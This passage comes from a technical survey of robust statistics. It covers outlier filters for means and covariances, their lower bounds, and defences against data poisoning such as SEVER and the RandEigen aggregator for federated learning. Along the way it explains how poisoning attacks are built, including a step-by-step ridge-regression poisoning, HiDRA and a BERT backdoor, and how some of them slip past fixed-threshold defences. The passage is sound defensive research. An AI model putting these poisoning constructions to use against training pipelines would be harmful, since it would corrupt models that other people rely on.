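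The analyst can also detect an unlucky run by counting the points the filter has removed, even though she can't tell how many of them were inliers. There are εn outliers, and the expected number of inliers removed is no larger, so the expected total is at most 2εn. If the filter has removed several times that many, either the run was unlucky or one of the assumptions is wrong. Running the filter again distinguishes the two, because if the assumptions hold, five independent runs are all unlucky with probability at most 1 in 243.

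Down-weighting gives a cleaner result that doesn't depend on randomness. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) show in *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* that the outliers lose at least as much total weight as the inliers in every round. Because the outliers start with only a fraction ε of the weight, the inliers can never lose more than that.

### Error rates and sample sizes

The error depends on δ, which depends on what the analyst knows about the clean distribution. If she knows it is sub-gaussian, its tails are at least as thin as a Gaussian's in every direction. If she knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, δ is larger because a small group of inliers can lie much further out. The table gives the rates Diakonikolas and Kane report, with worked figures for 5% outliers in 400 dimensions that leave out all constants.

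| Clean distribution | Error of the filter | Best possible error | Sample size | Error and sample size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | d/ε² | 0.09; 160,000 |
| Sub-gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.09; 160,000 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.11; 36,000 |
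| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | σ√ε | d/ε, times logarithmic factors | 0.22σ; 8,000 |

None of the errors depends on the dimension d, but the sample sizes do. Each sample size is the number of points n at which ordinary sampling error, √(d/n), falls to the size of the error in the second column. The weakest assumption needs the least data because its error is the largest.

The last row includes heavy-tailed distributions, which now and then produce an inlier very far from the rest. A sample containing such a point may not be stable. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that a large part of the sample is still stable, except with exponentially small probability. The proof then counts the few remaining inliers as extra outliers. For clean variance of at most 1, the error is of order

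√(d·log d / n) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n),

where τ is the probability that the bound fails. High confidence is cheap, because τ appears only in the last term. With 8,000 points and a failure probability of one in a million, that term is about 0.04.

The same paper removes the log d factor with a preliminary step called median-of-means. The analyst randomly divides the data into equal groups, with many more groups than outliers, and runs the filter on the group averages. Most groups contain no outlier, and averaging reduces the effect of heavy tails. But the error stays at √ε even when the inliers are Gaussian, a case where the ordinary filter does better.

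### Why no method can do much better

The lower bounds in the table all come from one construction. The adversary takes two clean distributions with different means and corrupts each so that the results are identical. The analyst cannot know which clean distribution was corrupted, so her error is at least half the distance between the means in at least one case. Extra data doesn't help, because it comes from the same corrupted distribution in either case.

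An adversary who adds 5% of the points can make samples from two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0.132 apart look the same. Wherever one density curve is lower, the adversary adds points to that dataset until it matches the other curve, so both datasets follow the higher of the two curves everywhere. No method can then tell which mean is the true one, so the unavoidable error is half of 0.132, or 0.066. One-sided outliers making up 5% of the data move the one-dimensional median by exactly this amount, so no method can beat the median against added points in one dimension. If the adversary can also delete points, the unavoidable error rises to 0.126.

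When the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, the adversary can place outliers where a few clean points could plausibly be. Suppose that in one case every clean point is at 0. In the other, 95% of the clean points are at 0 and 5% are at 4.47, so the variance is 0.95 and the mean is 0.22. If the adversary corrupts the first case so that 5% of the data is at 4.47, the result is identical to uncorrupted data from the second. Any estimate of the mean from this data must therefore be off by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases. For general ε, the distant points are at 1/√ε, and the means differ by √ε.

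Sub-gaussian tails limit this trick but do not prevent it. A group of size ε can lie no further out than about √(2·log(1/ε)), or 2.4 units at 5%, so hiding or inventing such a group moves the mean by order ε√log(1/ε). If the clean data is exactly Gaussian, the analyst knows how many points belong in the tail. This removes the ambiguity, which is why the best possible error in the table's first row is smaller than the filter's.

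### The remaining gap for Gaussian data

An adversary who can replace points can exploit that gap. He can delete the lowest 5% of Gaussian inliers along v, which lowers the variance, and replace them with outliers about 2.3 units out on the other side. This brings the variance along v back to exactly 1 but moves the mean by 0.22. A test of the top eigenvalue cannot detect this, however much data there is. If he could only add points, he could move the mean by at most 0.05 before the variance exceeded 1.

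The altered data is lopsided, so a method that also examined third and higher moments could detect the change. But the number of such moments grows quickly with the dimension. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that there is no fast way to avoid this problem. The evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which cannot use individual points, only averages of chosen functions over the data, up to some tolerance. Most standard techniques, including the filter, fit this description or have versions that do.

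To reach an error of O(ε), a statistical-query algorithm needs a running time of at least d raised to a power of order (log(1/ε))^(1/4). That exponent grows as ε shrinks, so no polynomial running time is enough. The proof uses corrupted distributions that are exactly Gaussian in every direction but one, and match the Gaussian's lower moments in that direction. The non-Gaussian direction can be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and each query can rule out only a few of them. An algorithm that filters on higher moments reaches O(ε) with an exponent of order √log(1/ε).

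The lower bound is proved only for statistical-query algorithms, so another kind of algorithm might beat it. It also does not apply when the adversary can only add points. For that case, concurrent work gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches O(ε) error. In practice the gap is small, since the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.7 for 5% outliers and 2.6 for 0.1%.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) cite hardness results suggesting that fast algorithms cannot achieve an error below order √ε without knowing the covariance of the clean data, even when that data has thin tails.

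### Why the filter doesn't get stuck

Finding weights that minimise the top eigenvalue is not a convex problem, so a method that improves the weights step by step could in principle get stuck at bad weights that no small change improves. In 2020, two groups explained why this does not happen to the filter.

Zhu and colleagues examined the points at which such a method could stop. If ε is below one third, every one of them has a top eigenvalue within a factor of ((1−ε)/(1−3ε))² of the lowest possible, or about 1.25 for 5% outliers. Above one third, some stopping points are arbitrarily bad. The filter avoids them by starting from equal weights, and its guarantee extends to any ε below one half. If the inliers have variance at most σ² in every direction, the error relative to their mean is at most

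σ√(ε/(1−ε)) + σ√(2ε)/(1−2ε).

This bound has no hidden constants. It is 0.58σ for 5% outliers, 0.89σ for 10%, 1.6σ for 20%, 5.3σ for 40% and 10.4σ for 45%. An ideal method with unlimited computing time would achieve 6σ at 45%, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can match that.

Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, treat the filter as a repeated game. In each round, the filter assigns weights to the points, and its loss is the weighted average of the outlier scores, which is the top eigenvalue. It then shrinks each point's weight in proportion to its score. This is a standard strategy called multiplicative weights, and by a general theorem its average loss over many rounds is nearly as low as that of the best fixed weights. Equal weights on the inliers alone have low loss in every round, because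 inliers have small variance in every direction. The filter's average loss is therefore low too, so its loss must be low in at least one round, and the analyst keeps the weights from the round with the lowest loss.

The argument is short, but its constants are again loose. The main theorem assumes at most 10% outliers and guarantees a top eigenvalue within a factor of 60 of the target, although a variant works for outlier fractions up to one half. Hopkins and colleagues also show that the same weighting procedure handles heavy-tailed data with no adversary.

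No method can return a single reliable mean once outliers make up half the data, but Steinhardt and colleagues show that an analyst can still produce a short list of candidates. If a fraction α of the points are resilient inliers, a list of about 2/α candidates is enough to include one close to the true mean. The analyst would need other information to identify that candidate.

### If the analyst does not know ε

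If the true fraction of outliers exceeds the analyst's assumed ε, the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming a larger ε reduces that risk but allows the adversary to cause more error. In the published code, raising the assumed fraction from 5% to 20% raises the stopping limit from 1.45 to 1.97. An adversary who has added 5% of outliers could then leave the mean off by 0.23 instead of 0.16.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for converting an estimator that needs a tight upper bound on ε into one that needs none, with essentially the same accuracy. A simple argument shows why this is possible. The analyst runs the filter for a range of values of ε and draws a ball around each estimate, with the guaranteed error for that ε as its radius. Every ball for an ε at or above the true fraction contains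 the true mean, so all of these balls overlap. She picks the smallest ε whose ball overlaps the ball for every larger ε. This ε is no higher than the true fraction, and its ball overlaps the ball for the true fraction, so her error is at most three times the guaranteed error for the true fraction.

She cannot draw the balls without a limit on the clean variance, however, and that is often harder to supply.

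### If clean data varies much more in some directions

Real data often varies far more in a few directions than in the rest. In documents, for instance, length may affect every word count at once. Suppose clean Gaussian data in 400 dimensions has variance 20 in one direction and 1 in all the others. Its top eigenvalue is about as high as that of the attacked data in the previous section's first example.

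An analyst who expects variance 1 in every direction will treat this as an attack. To bring the variance in that direction below 1.45, the filter must delete at least 64% of the data, all of it clean. These deletions leave the mean unchanged if the data is symmetric but shift it if the data is skewed.

She could instead accept a variance of 20 in every direction. The filter then leaves the clean data alone, but it also misses the attack that moved the mean by one unit, because that attack's top eigenvalue of 19.95 is just under the new limit. This shift matches the theoretical error σ√ε, which is 1.0 for σ² = 20 and 5% outliers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia point out that essentially the same algorithm works when σ² is unknown, but the error still scales with the largest natural variance. The remedy is to rescale the data using an estimate of the clean covariance, but the adversary can corrupt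 that estimate too.

Experiments on real data suggest that these assumptions matter. Anderson and Phillips tested robust estimators on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained model represents a word, text or image. One test used images of cats as inliers and images of dogs as outliers, and another used 300-dimensional embeddings of unpleasant words as inliers. One estimator that had done well on embeddings from language models did worse on the words, which they attribute to its sensitivity to distributional assumptions. When they varied the amount of data, only two estimators clearly beat the ordinary mean, even with far more points than dimensions: median-of-means and a relative of the filter that scores points along many directions at once. With 10% outliers, both came close to the error of the inliers' own mean.

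## Unknown covariance, large datasets and sparse signals

An analyst who needs to rescale her data but has no trustworthy estimate of the clean covariance can use a second filter to estimate it from the poisoned data.

### Estimating a covariance as a mean

She first removes the unknown mean by pairing the points at random, subtracting one member of each pair from the other and dividing by √2. For clean data, these scaled differences have mean zero and covariance Σ, the matrix she wants to estimate. As Diakonikolas and Kane note, pairing can double the corrupted fraction to 2ε, because one outlier corrupts its whole pair.

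For each difference x, xxᵀ is a d × d matrix whose (i, j) entry is xᵢxⱼ. The mean of these matrices is Σ, so estimating a covariance amounts to estimating a mean from points with d² coordinates instead of d.

A direction in this larger space is a symmetric d × d matrix A, and the projection of xxᵀ onto A is xᵀAx, a degree-2 polynomial in the coordinates of x. The covariance filter therefore looks for a degree-2 polynomial with too much variance and removes the points where the polynomial's value is far from its average.

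If the clean data is Gaussian, Σ determines how much variance each polynomial should have. For example, along a direction with variance s, the squared projection has variance 2s². The filter can therefore tell clean Gaussian data with variance 20 along v from the attacked data with 5% outliers placed 20 units out, which looked alike in the previous section.

In the clean data, the squared differences along v have variance 2 × 20² = 800. In the attacked data, most pairs contain two inliers, and their squared differences average 1. Another 9.5% of pairs contain an inlier and an outlier, and their squared differences average about 200. Across all pairs, the squared differences have a variance of about 3,460, over four times what a Gaussian would give. The mixed pairs account for about 91% of the total score. After the filter removes them, the estimated variance falls to about 1, and the analyst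 can use it to rescale the data and run the ordinary filter.

The expected variance of each polynomial depends on Σ, which the analyst doesn't know. Diakonikolas and Kane describe starting with an upper bound on Σ, which limits how much variance the polynomials can have in clean data. Filtering with that limit gives a better estimate of Σ, and therefore a tighter limit. The analyst repeats this until the estimate stops improving.

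For Gaussian inliers, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)).

The left side is the error in relative Frobenius norm, which is computed by rescaling the space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix I, subtracting I from the rescaled estimate, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The relative error in any single direction is no larger than this norm, because the norm combines the errors in all directions. For 5% outliers, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15. The bound has log(1/ε) where the bound for the mean has √log(1/ε), because squares of Gaussian variables have heavier tails than the variables themselves, so an adversary can hide outliers further out.

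This guarantee depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If clean data has heavier tails, its squared differences also vary more than the formula predicts, and the filter may delete good points.

### The cost of d² coordinates

The covariance filter needs about d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The first analysis by Diakonikolas and colleagues required about d³/ε². For d = 512 and 5% outliers (ε = 0.05), d²/ε² is about 105 million samples, compared with 205,000 for estimating the mean.

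Memory is also a problem. A symmetric 512 × 512 matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and the covariance matrix of those entries has about 17 billion, which take up 69 gigabytes at four bytes each. With 20 dimensions, the sample size falls to 160,000 and the covariance matrix has 44,100 entries. Analysts therefore usually reduce the number of dimensions first, for instance before whitening a neural network's activations to look for backdoors. They have to choose carefully which dimensions to keep, because no later step can find outliers that lie only in the discarded ones.

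An analyst who has some trusted data can avoid robust covariance estimation. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) rescaled a set of images using the covariance of about 5,000 other images from the same collection. They found that fairly crude approximations to the clean covariance were good enough to detect outliers.

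### Outliers in many directions

A single round of the basic filter is fast, taking about nd operations times a logarithmic factor. The usual way to find a top eigenvector is power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix. Each multiplication can be done in two passes over the data, without forming the matrix.

An adversary can force many rounds by spreading outliers over many perpendicular directions, because the filter handles only one direction at a time. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge point out in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) that the number of rounds can grow in proportion to d. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, one pass reads 10 billion numbers, and 10,000 rounds would read at least 100 trillion.

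Cheng and colleagues gave the first algorithm that avoids this extra factor of d. It guesses the mean, then looks for weights on the points that make the weighted average squared distance from the guess small in every direction. No weight may exceed 1/((1−ε)n), so the algorithm can't put all the weight on a few points near the guess. If the guess is good, such weights exist, and the weighted mean is an accurate estimate. If the guess is far off, no weights work, because the inliers lie to one side of it. The failed search shows which side, and the algorithm uses this to make a new guess that is closer to the true mean by a constant factor.

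The algorithm's running time is nearly linear in nd, but it also includes a factor that Dong and colleagues give as 1/ε⁶, which is 64 million for 5% outliers. Ignoring constants, the basic filter would be faster even in its worst case unless the data had more than 64 million dimensions. The algorithm also needs a type of specialised optimisation software that Dong and colleagues described as not yet practical.

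### Quantum entropy scoring

Dong and colleagues kept the filter but changed the outlier score, so that one round can act on many directions. Let Σ̄ be the covariance of the current data, and let α be a number that the analyst chooses. Define

U = exp(αΣ̄) / tr exp(αΣ̄).

The matrix exponential exp keeps the eigenvectors of αΣ̄ and replaces each eigenvalue αλ with e^(αλ). The trace, tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues, so dividing by it makes the eigenvalues of U add up to 1. The quantum entropy score of a point x is

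τ(x) = (x − mean)ᵀ U (x − mean).

This is a weighted average of the squared projections onto all d eigenvectors, with more weight on directions of high variance. At α = 0, all the weights are equal, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α tends to infinity, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector, and the score becomes the squared projection used by the basic filter. The method runs on ordinary computers and takes its name from the "quantum entropy" of U, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. U maximises the sum of this entropy and α times the average variance.

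One test used synthetic data in 128 dimensions, with 20% outliers in tight clusters on both sides of the mean along several perpendicular directions. If there are 16 such directions and the clusters lie 8.9 units from the mean, the outliers have a squared distance of about 80, compared with about 128 for the inliers, so a distance check would miss them. If the top eigenvector lines up with one of the 16 directions, the basic filter gives high scores to a sixteenth of the outliers and scores near zero to the rest.

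The quantum entropy score detects all of them at once. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 after dividing the covariance by its top eigenvalue. With that setting, every outlier scores about 2.8, while inliers average 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

They also ran tests on word embeddings from a Sherlock Holmes novel mixed with embeddings from Wikipedia articles, and on photographs with dead pixels added. On all three kinds of data, over a wide range of α, the new score ranked outliers above inliers more reliably than either distance or the top eigenvector alone. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions. The method works best when the inliers have about equal variance in all directions, so rescaling is still necessary.

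Dong and colleagues proved that a version of this filter for estimating the mean needs only about (log d)² rounds. It bases U on the covariance matrices from several rounds rather than the current one alone. It uses random projections to approximate the scores to within 1%, which avoids storing the d² entries of U. The total running time is nearly linear in nd regardless of ε, and the error matches the basic filter's up to constants and logarithmic factors. However, the constants are large. Their proof sketch allows 20·log d rounds to lower the top eigenvalue by a quarter, or about 184 rounds for d = 10,000. The basic filter may well be faster on data where it stops after a few rounds.

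### Sparse means

Sometimes the analyst knows that only a few coordinates of the mean differ from zero. A disease might change the activity of five genes out of 10,000. She wants to use far fewer samples than dimensions, but the noise floor prevents the basic filter from working. With 1,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, sampling noise alone raises the top eigenvalue of clean data from 1 to about 17.

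She can restrict the search to sparse directions, which have at most k non-zero coordinates. There are far fewer of these, so chance produces much less excess variance among them. She also loses little by ignoring the other directions. If the true mean and her estimate each have at most k non-zero coordinates, their difference has at most 2k, so only outliers that shift her estimate along sparse directions can do much harm.

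Finding the sparse direction with the most variance is hard. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 5 coordinates out of 10,000, and even approximating the best direction closely is NP-hard in general. The standard solution is to search over a larger set that is easier to handle. If v has length one and at most k non-zero coordinates, the absolute values of the entries of vvᵀ add up to at most k. The larger set contains every matrix with trace 1, no negative eigenvalues and entries whose absolute values add up to at most k. Searching it is a semidefinite program, solvable in polynomial time, but *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* reports that existing general solvers need time of order d⁴ or more. For d = 10,000, d⁴ is 10¹⁶ operations.

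The 2026 paper reduces this to order d², or 10⁸ operations in the same example, when k is very small compared with d. This is possible because the filter works without the best sparse direction. After suitable scaling, the algorithm either guarantees that no k-sparse direction has variance above 2 or returns a "witness" with variance at least 1. The witness may be a somewhat less sparse direction, with up to a constant times k² non-zero coordinates, or a matrix W from the relaxed search. The filter can score points by (x − mean)ᵀW(x − mean), which has the same form as the quantum entropy score. To find a witness quickly, the algorithm links strongly correlated coordinates and searches only among groups of closely linked ones.

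A second version takes time of order d^1.72 for very small samples, ignoring factors that depend on k. It finds strong correlations with a faster method that avoids computing the full covariance matrix. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) had proposed this strategy.

The number of samples needed depends on the tails of the clean data. For sub-gaussian inliers with variance 1 in every direction, the method needs about k²·log(d)/ε² samples. With k = 5, d = 10,000 and 5% outliers, that is about 92,000, compared with 4 million for the basic filter (ignoring constants). For heavier tails, it needs about k⁴·log(d)/ε. The savings are then much smaller, and in this example they disappear at about k = 10, where k⁴ equals d.

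The paper also corrects earlier work that claimed similar accuracy for the slower semidefinite method on sub-gaussian data, but used an inequality that does not hold for all sub-gaussian distributions. The new paper gives a valid proof. Its results are all theoretical, so how fast the algorithms run in practice is an open question.

### A filter for distributed training

In federated learning, many computers (the clients) train a shared model, each on its own data. At each step, every client sends a server its gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each model parameter would affect the model's error. The server averages the gradients and uses the result to update the model. A malicious client can send any numbers in place of its gradient, so the server has to estimate a mean from corrupted points.

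These problems have few points but a huge number of dimensions. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, used image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters and the language model BERT with about 134 million. BERT's full covariance matrix would take up about 70 million gigabytes. Earlier implementations of the filter therefore split each gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filtered each chunk separately. An attacker can then make shifts that are too small to notice in each chunk but add up to a large shift overall, as the 2024 attack HiDRA does. Kolluri and another member of the team had helped to design HiDRA.

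Their method, RandEigen, makes two changes to the filter:

- It projects all the gradients onto a much smaller number of random directions, about 100·log d. That is roughly 1,250 for the image classifiers and 1,870 for BERT. It then runs the filter on these shorter lists, with independent random removal, and averages the original gradients of the surviving clients.
- It does not need a limit based on the clean variance. It stops when the top eigenvalue changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds, after 2εn rounds, or when no more than (1−5ε)n points remain. (With 20% outliers, the setting for their main results, this last limit is zero.)

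RandEigen's running time is nearly linear in nd. In tests on image classifiers, it took 2 to 3 seconds per training step, while the chunked filter took 32 to 42. The table shows some of the results with 20% malicious clients. The image tests had 100 clients and the BERT tests had 20. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Test | Measure | No defence | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
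|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no malicious clients | Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| MNIST, HiDRA | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT, HiDRA | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, targeted misclassification | Attack success | 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| BERT, backdoor | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

RandEigen's clearest advantage was against HiDRA. The two methods did about equally well against most of the other attacks. RandEigen also worked in centralised training, where it reduced the success rate of one data-poisoning attack from 87% to 4.2% and of another from 93% to 3.1%, with little loss of accuracy.

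The HiDRA result is less conclusive than it looks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested is closely tuned to the fixed threshold in earlier defences, which RandEigen doesn't use. The tests don't show how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed around its stopping rule.

The theory is also weaker than the experiments. The proof assumes that fewer than one client in 12 is malicious, and it bounds the expected error by √20·(2/ε + 2) times the clean standard deviation, where ε is the fraction of outliers. That is 188 standard deviations for 5% outliers and 903 for 1%, so the bound gets worse as the attack gets smaller. For the basic filter, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound of 0.58 standard deviations at 5%.

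In 2019, Dong and colleagues had already combined nearly linear running time with an error that does not grow with the dimension, although Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first method to do so. RandEigen's measured speed-up is relative to an implementation that builds a covariance matrix for every chunk, which a filter using power iteration on the full gradients would not need to do.

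## SEVER: scoring training points by their gradients

The filter estimates a mean or a covariance, but most people with a training set want a model. Training one means finding parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on each example. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use the filter for this. The analyst trains the model as usual, then filters the examples by their gradients.

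### Why harmful points have unusual gradients

The loss on example i is fᵢ(w), where w is the list of the model's d parameters. The gradient of this loss, ∇fᵢ(w), has one entry per parameter. For an example with features x and label y, linear regression predicts w·x. Its loss is usually ½(w·x − y)², which has gradient (w·x − y)x, the prediction error times the features.

Training ends when no small change in the parameters would lower the average loss. If the parameters are unconstrained, the average gradient is then zero. Each example affects this condition only through its own gradient. If an outlier's gradient is zero at the fitted parameters, the remaining gradients would still average zero without it, so the outlier has no influence on the current fit.

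Suppose instead that a fraction ε of the examples are harmful outliers, so that at the fitted parameters the clean gradients average g instead of zero. The outliers' gradients must cancel this, so they average −g(1−ε)/ε. With 5% outliers, that average is 19 times as long as g and points the opposite way. The outliers therefore add at least (1−ε)|g|²/ε to the variance of the gradients along g, by the same identity that applies to a shifted mean.

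The certificate for the mean carries over too. If the gradients have low variance in every direction, the clean gradients must average close to zero. The fitted parameters are then an approximate critical point for the clean data, meaning that no small permitted step would lower the clean loss quickly. ("Permitted" matters when the analyst restricts the parameters to some region.)

With the loss ½|w − x|², SEVER becomes the ordinary filter for estimating a mean, because the best w is the mean of the data and each point's gradient is w − x.

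### The algorithm

SEVER wraps an ordinary training procedure, the base learner, which can be anything that finds an approximate critical point of the average loss. It starts with the whole training set and repeats these steps:

1. Train the base learner on the current examples to get parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at w.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix G.
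4. Find the top right singular vector v of G, which is the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix.
5. Give each example the outlier score ((∇fᵢ(w) − average gradient)·v)².
6. If the average score is below a chosen limit, keep every example. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score and remove every example that scores at least that much.
7. If step 6 removed nothing, return w. If it removed anything, go back to step 1.

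Steps 3 to 6 are the filter with a random threshold, applied to gradients. Like the ordinary filter, SEVER must stop within n rounds. Apart from the training runs, the main computation in each round is finding one singular vector. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed fraction of the examples in each of a few rounds.

Step 6 of the published pseudocode for the random version appears to contain a slip. It compares the sum of the scores with a constant times σ, where σ is an upper limit on the clean gradients' standard deviation in any direction. But the sum grows with the number of examples, and the scores are in units of σ². *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) restates the algorithm and compares the average score with a constant times σ².

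### A poisoned regression, step by step

Diakonikolas and colleagues designed an attack on ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. The attack makes the model learn nothing. Given clean examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the adversary adds n_bad copies of a single false example:

x_bad = (1/(α·n_bad)) Σ yᵢxᵢ and y_bad = −β.

He can choose α and β freely. If they are equal, the gradients at w = 0 cancel exactly. The penalty also has zero gradient there, so w = 0 is the best fit for any penalty strength, and the model predicts zero for every input.

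The simplest case has no penalty and no noise. The clean features are standard Gaussian in 500 dimensions, and the clean labels are y = x·w*, where the true parameters w* have length one. The adversary adds one outlier for every ten clean examples and sets α = β = 1. In a very large sample, the average of yᵢxᵢ over the clean examples is w*, so each outlier has features 10w* and label −1.

At w = 0, a clean example has gradient −yx, and the clean gradients average −w*. An outlier has gradient +10w*. Ten clean gradients and one outlier gradient add up to zero on average, so training stops at w = 0.

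The outliers pass the obvious checks:

- Their features have length 10, while clean features have length about √500, or 22.
- Their loss is 0.5, exactly the clean average. About a third of the clean examples have a higher loss.
- Their gradients have length 10, and about two thirds of the clean gradients are longer.

A length of 10 might look suspicious, because nearly all clean examples have lengths between 20 and 25. If the adversary sets α and β to 0.45 instead, the features have length 22 and the loss falls to 0.1, which is even less conspicuous. The adversary can change the length and loss in this way, but the gradient must remain 10w*, because a smaller one would not cancel the clean gradients.

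SEVER's score picks out the outliers because it measures the gradients along one direction. Along w*, each outlier scores 10² = 100, while a clean example scores (x·w*)⁴, which averages 3 for a Gaussian. The average score over all the data is 13/1.1, or about 11.8. In any direction perpendicular to w*, the outliers contribute nothing and the variance is about 0.9, so the top singular vector is w*.

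With 5,000 clean examples and 500 outliers, the outliers hold 77% of the total score. About eight clean examples score above the outliers' 100, and the highest typically scores around 200, because the fourth power of a Gaussian has a long tail. The random threshold falls below 100 in about half of draws, and SEVER then removes all the outliers. In the other half, it removes a few extreme clean examples, retrains a model that still predicts almost zero, and draws a new threshold. At these scores, a round removes an average of 250 outliers and about 75 clean examples.

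Once the outliers are gone, the base learner recovers w* exactly if at least 500 clean examples remain. Every gradient is then zero, and SEVER stops.

Using fewer outliers makes the attack easier to detect. If the adversary could add only one outlier per hundred clean examples, each outlier would need a gradient of 100w* to cancel the clean gradients, and would score 10,000.

### Why filtering the features is not enough

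The ordinary filter, applied to the features alone, would also catch this attack easily, because the outliers raise the variance of the features along w* from 1 to about 9.2.

But a filter on features ignores the labels. An adversary could copy the features of real examples and give the copies the label −10(x·w*). The distribution of features stays the same, so the filter cannot detect the copies. Their gradients at w = 0 still average 10w*, so the attack again reduces the fit to zero, and the copies score 300 on average along w*. This version has a high loss, so a check on the loss would catch it too. The gradient combines the features with the prediction error, so a filter on gradients can detect both attacks.

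A filter on features can also throw away good data, since an example with extreme features and a correct label is often especially informative. SEVER is more likely to keep such an example. Once the model fits well, the prediction error on the example is small, so its gradient is also small unless its features are extreme enough to offset the small error.

### Why SEVER has to retrain

In ordinary filtering, the points stay fixed as the analyst removes some of them, but in SEVER every gradient changes when the parameters change. These changes give the adversary another way to mask outliers.

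For example, a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, uses labels of +1 or −1 and the loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). If an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a large enough margin, its loss and gradient are both zero. Otherwise, its gradient is −yx. Some of an adversary's examples may have zero gradient under the poisoned classifier, so their scores are near zero in the first round. When SEVER removes other outliers and retrains, the boundary moves, and these examples may end up on the wrong side with large gradients. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw this in some attacks on a spam classifier, where outliers with zero gradient in one round had high scores in the next.

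An analyst who trained once and filtered the same gradients several times would miss such outliers. She has to retrain after each removal.

Because the gradients change with the parameters, the stopping limit is also harder to choose than it is for a mean. In the regression example, the clean gradients have a variance of 2 along w* when w = 0 and no variance when w = w*. An analyst who wants to avoid deleting clean data at w = 0 needs a limit of at least 2. But if the adversary shrinks the fitted parameters only partway, to (1−s)w*, the gradient variance is 11.8s², so with a limit of 2 he can shrink them by 41% without triggering the filter. In their theory, Diakonikolas and colleagues can avoid this by running SEVER repeatedly, each time searching a smaller region around the last answer with a lower limit.

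### Filtering the gradients at every step

Most training procedures approach the best parameters gradually. Gradient descent starts from an initial guess, computes the average gradient, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. An analyst could make each step robust instead of retraining as SEVER does. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues developed this method independently in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), at about the same time as SEVER.

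The average gradient over the clean distribution is a mean, so any robust mean estimator can estimate it. SEVER would use the filter for this step, but Prasad and colleagues used Lai and colleagues' estimator, which splits the space into directions of high and low variance. For heavy-tailed data with no adversary, they instead used a form of median-of-means that takes the geometric median of the group averages.

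No such estimate is exact, so they also had to show that descent tolerates errors. They assume that, at a distance r from the best parameters, the error in the gradient is at most ar + b for constants a and b. The term ar is needed because clean gradients usually vary more when the parameters are further from the best ones. In a linear regression whose features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a step of size 1 from a distance r ends at most ar + b from the best parameters. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, an initial distance of 10 shrinks to at most 5.1, then 2.65, and eventually about 0.2. If a is 1 or more, this bound no longer guarantees progress. In simulations, the method did get stuck at its starting point when the fraction of outliers was high enough.

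One of those simulations resembles the ridge attack. Prasad and colleagues set 10% of the labels to zero and made the features of those examples p times as spread out as the clean ones, where p is the number of dimensions. With p = 100 and every true parameter equal to 1, ordinary least squares shrinks the parameters to about a thousandth of their true size. The outliers' prediction errors are about a tenth of the clean points' errors, so a defence that discards points with large errors removes good data. Robust gradient descent was the only method tested whose error did not grow with the dimension. In a similar classification test, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every label wrong, and a support vector machine did no better than guessing.

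They also used the method to restore photographs of faces partly covered by random blocks, treating the covered pixels as outliers. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares, 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

### Comparing the two approaches

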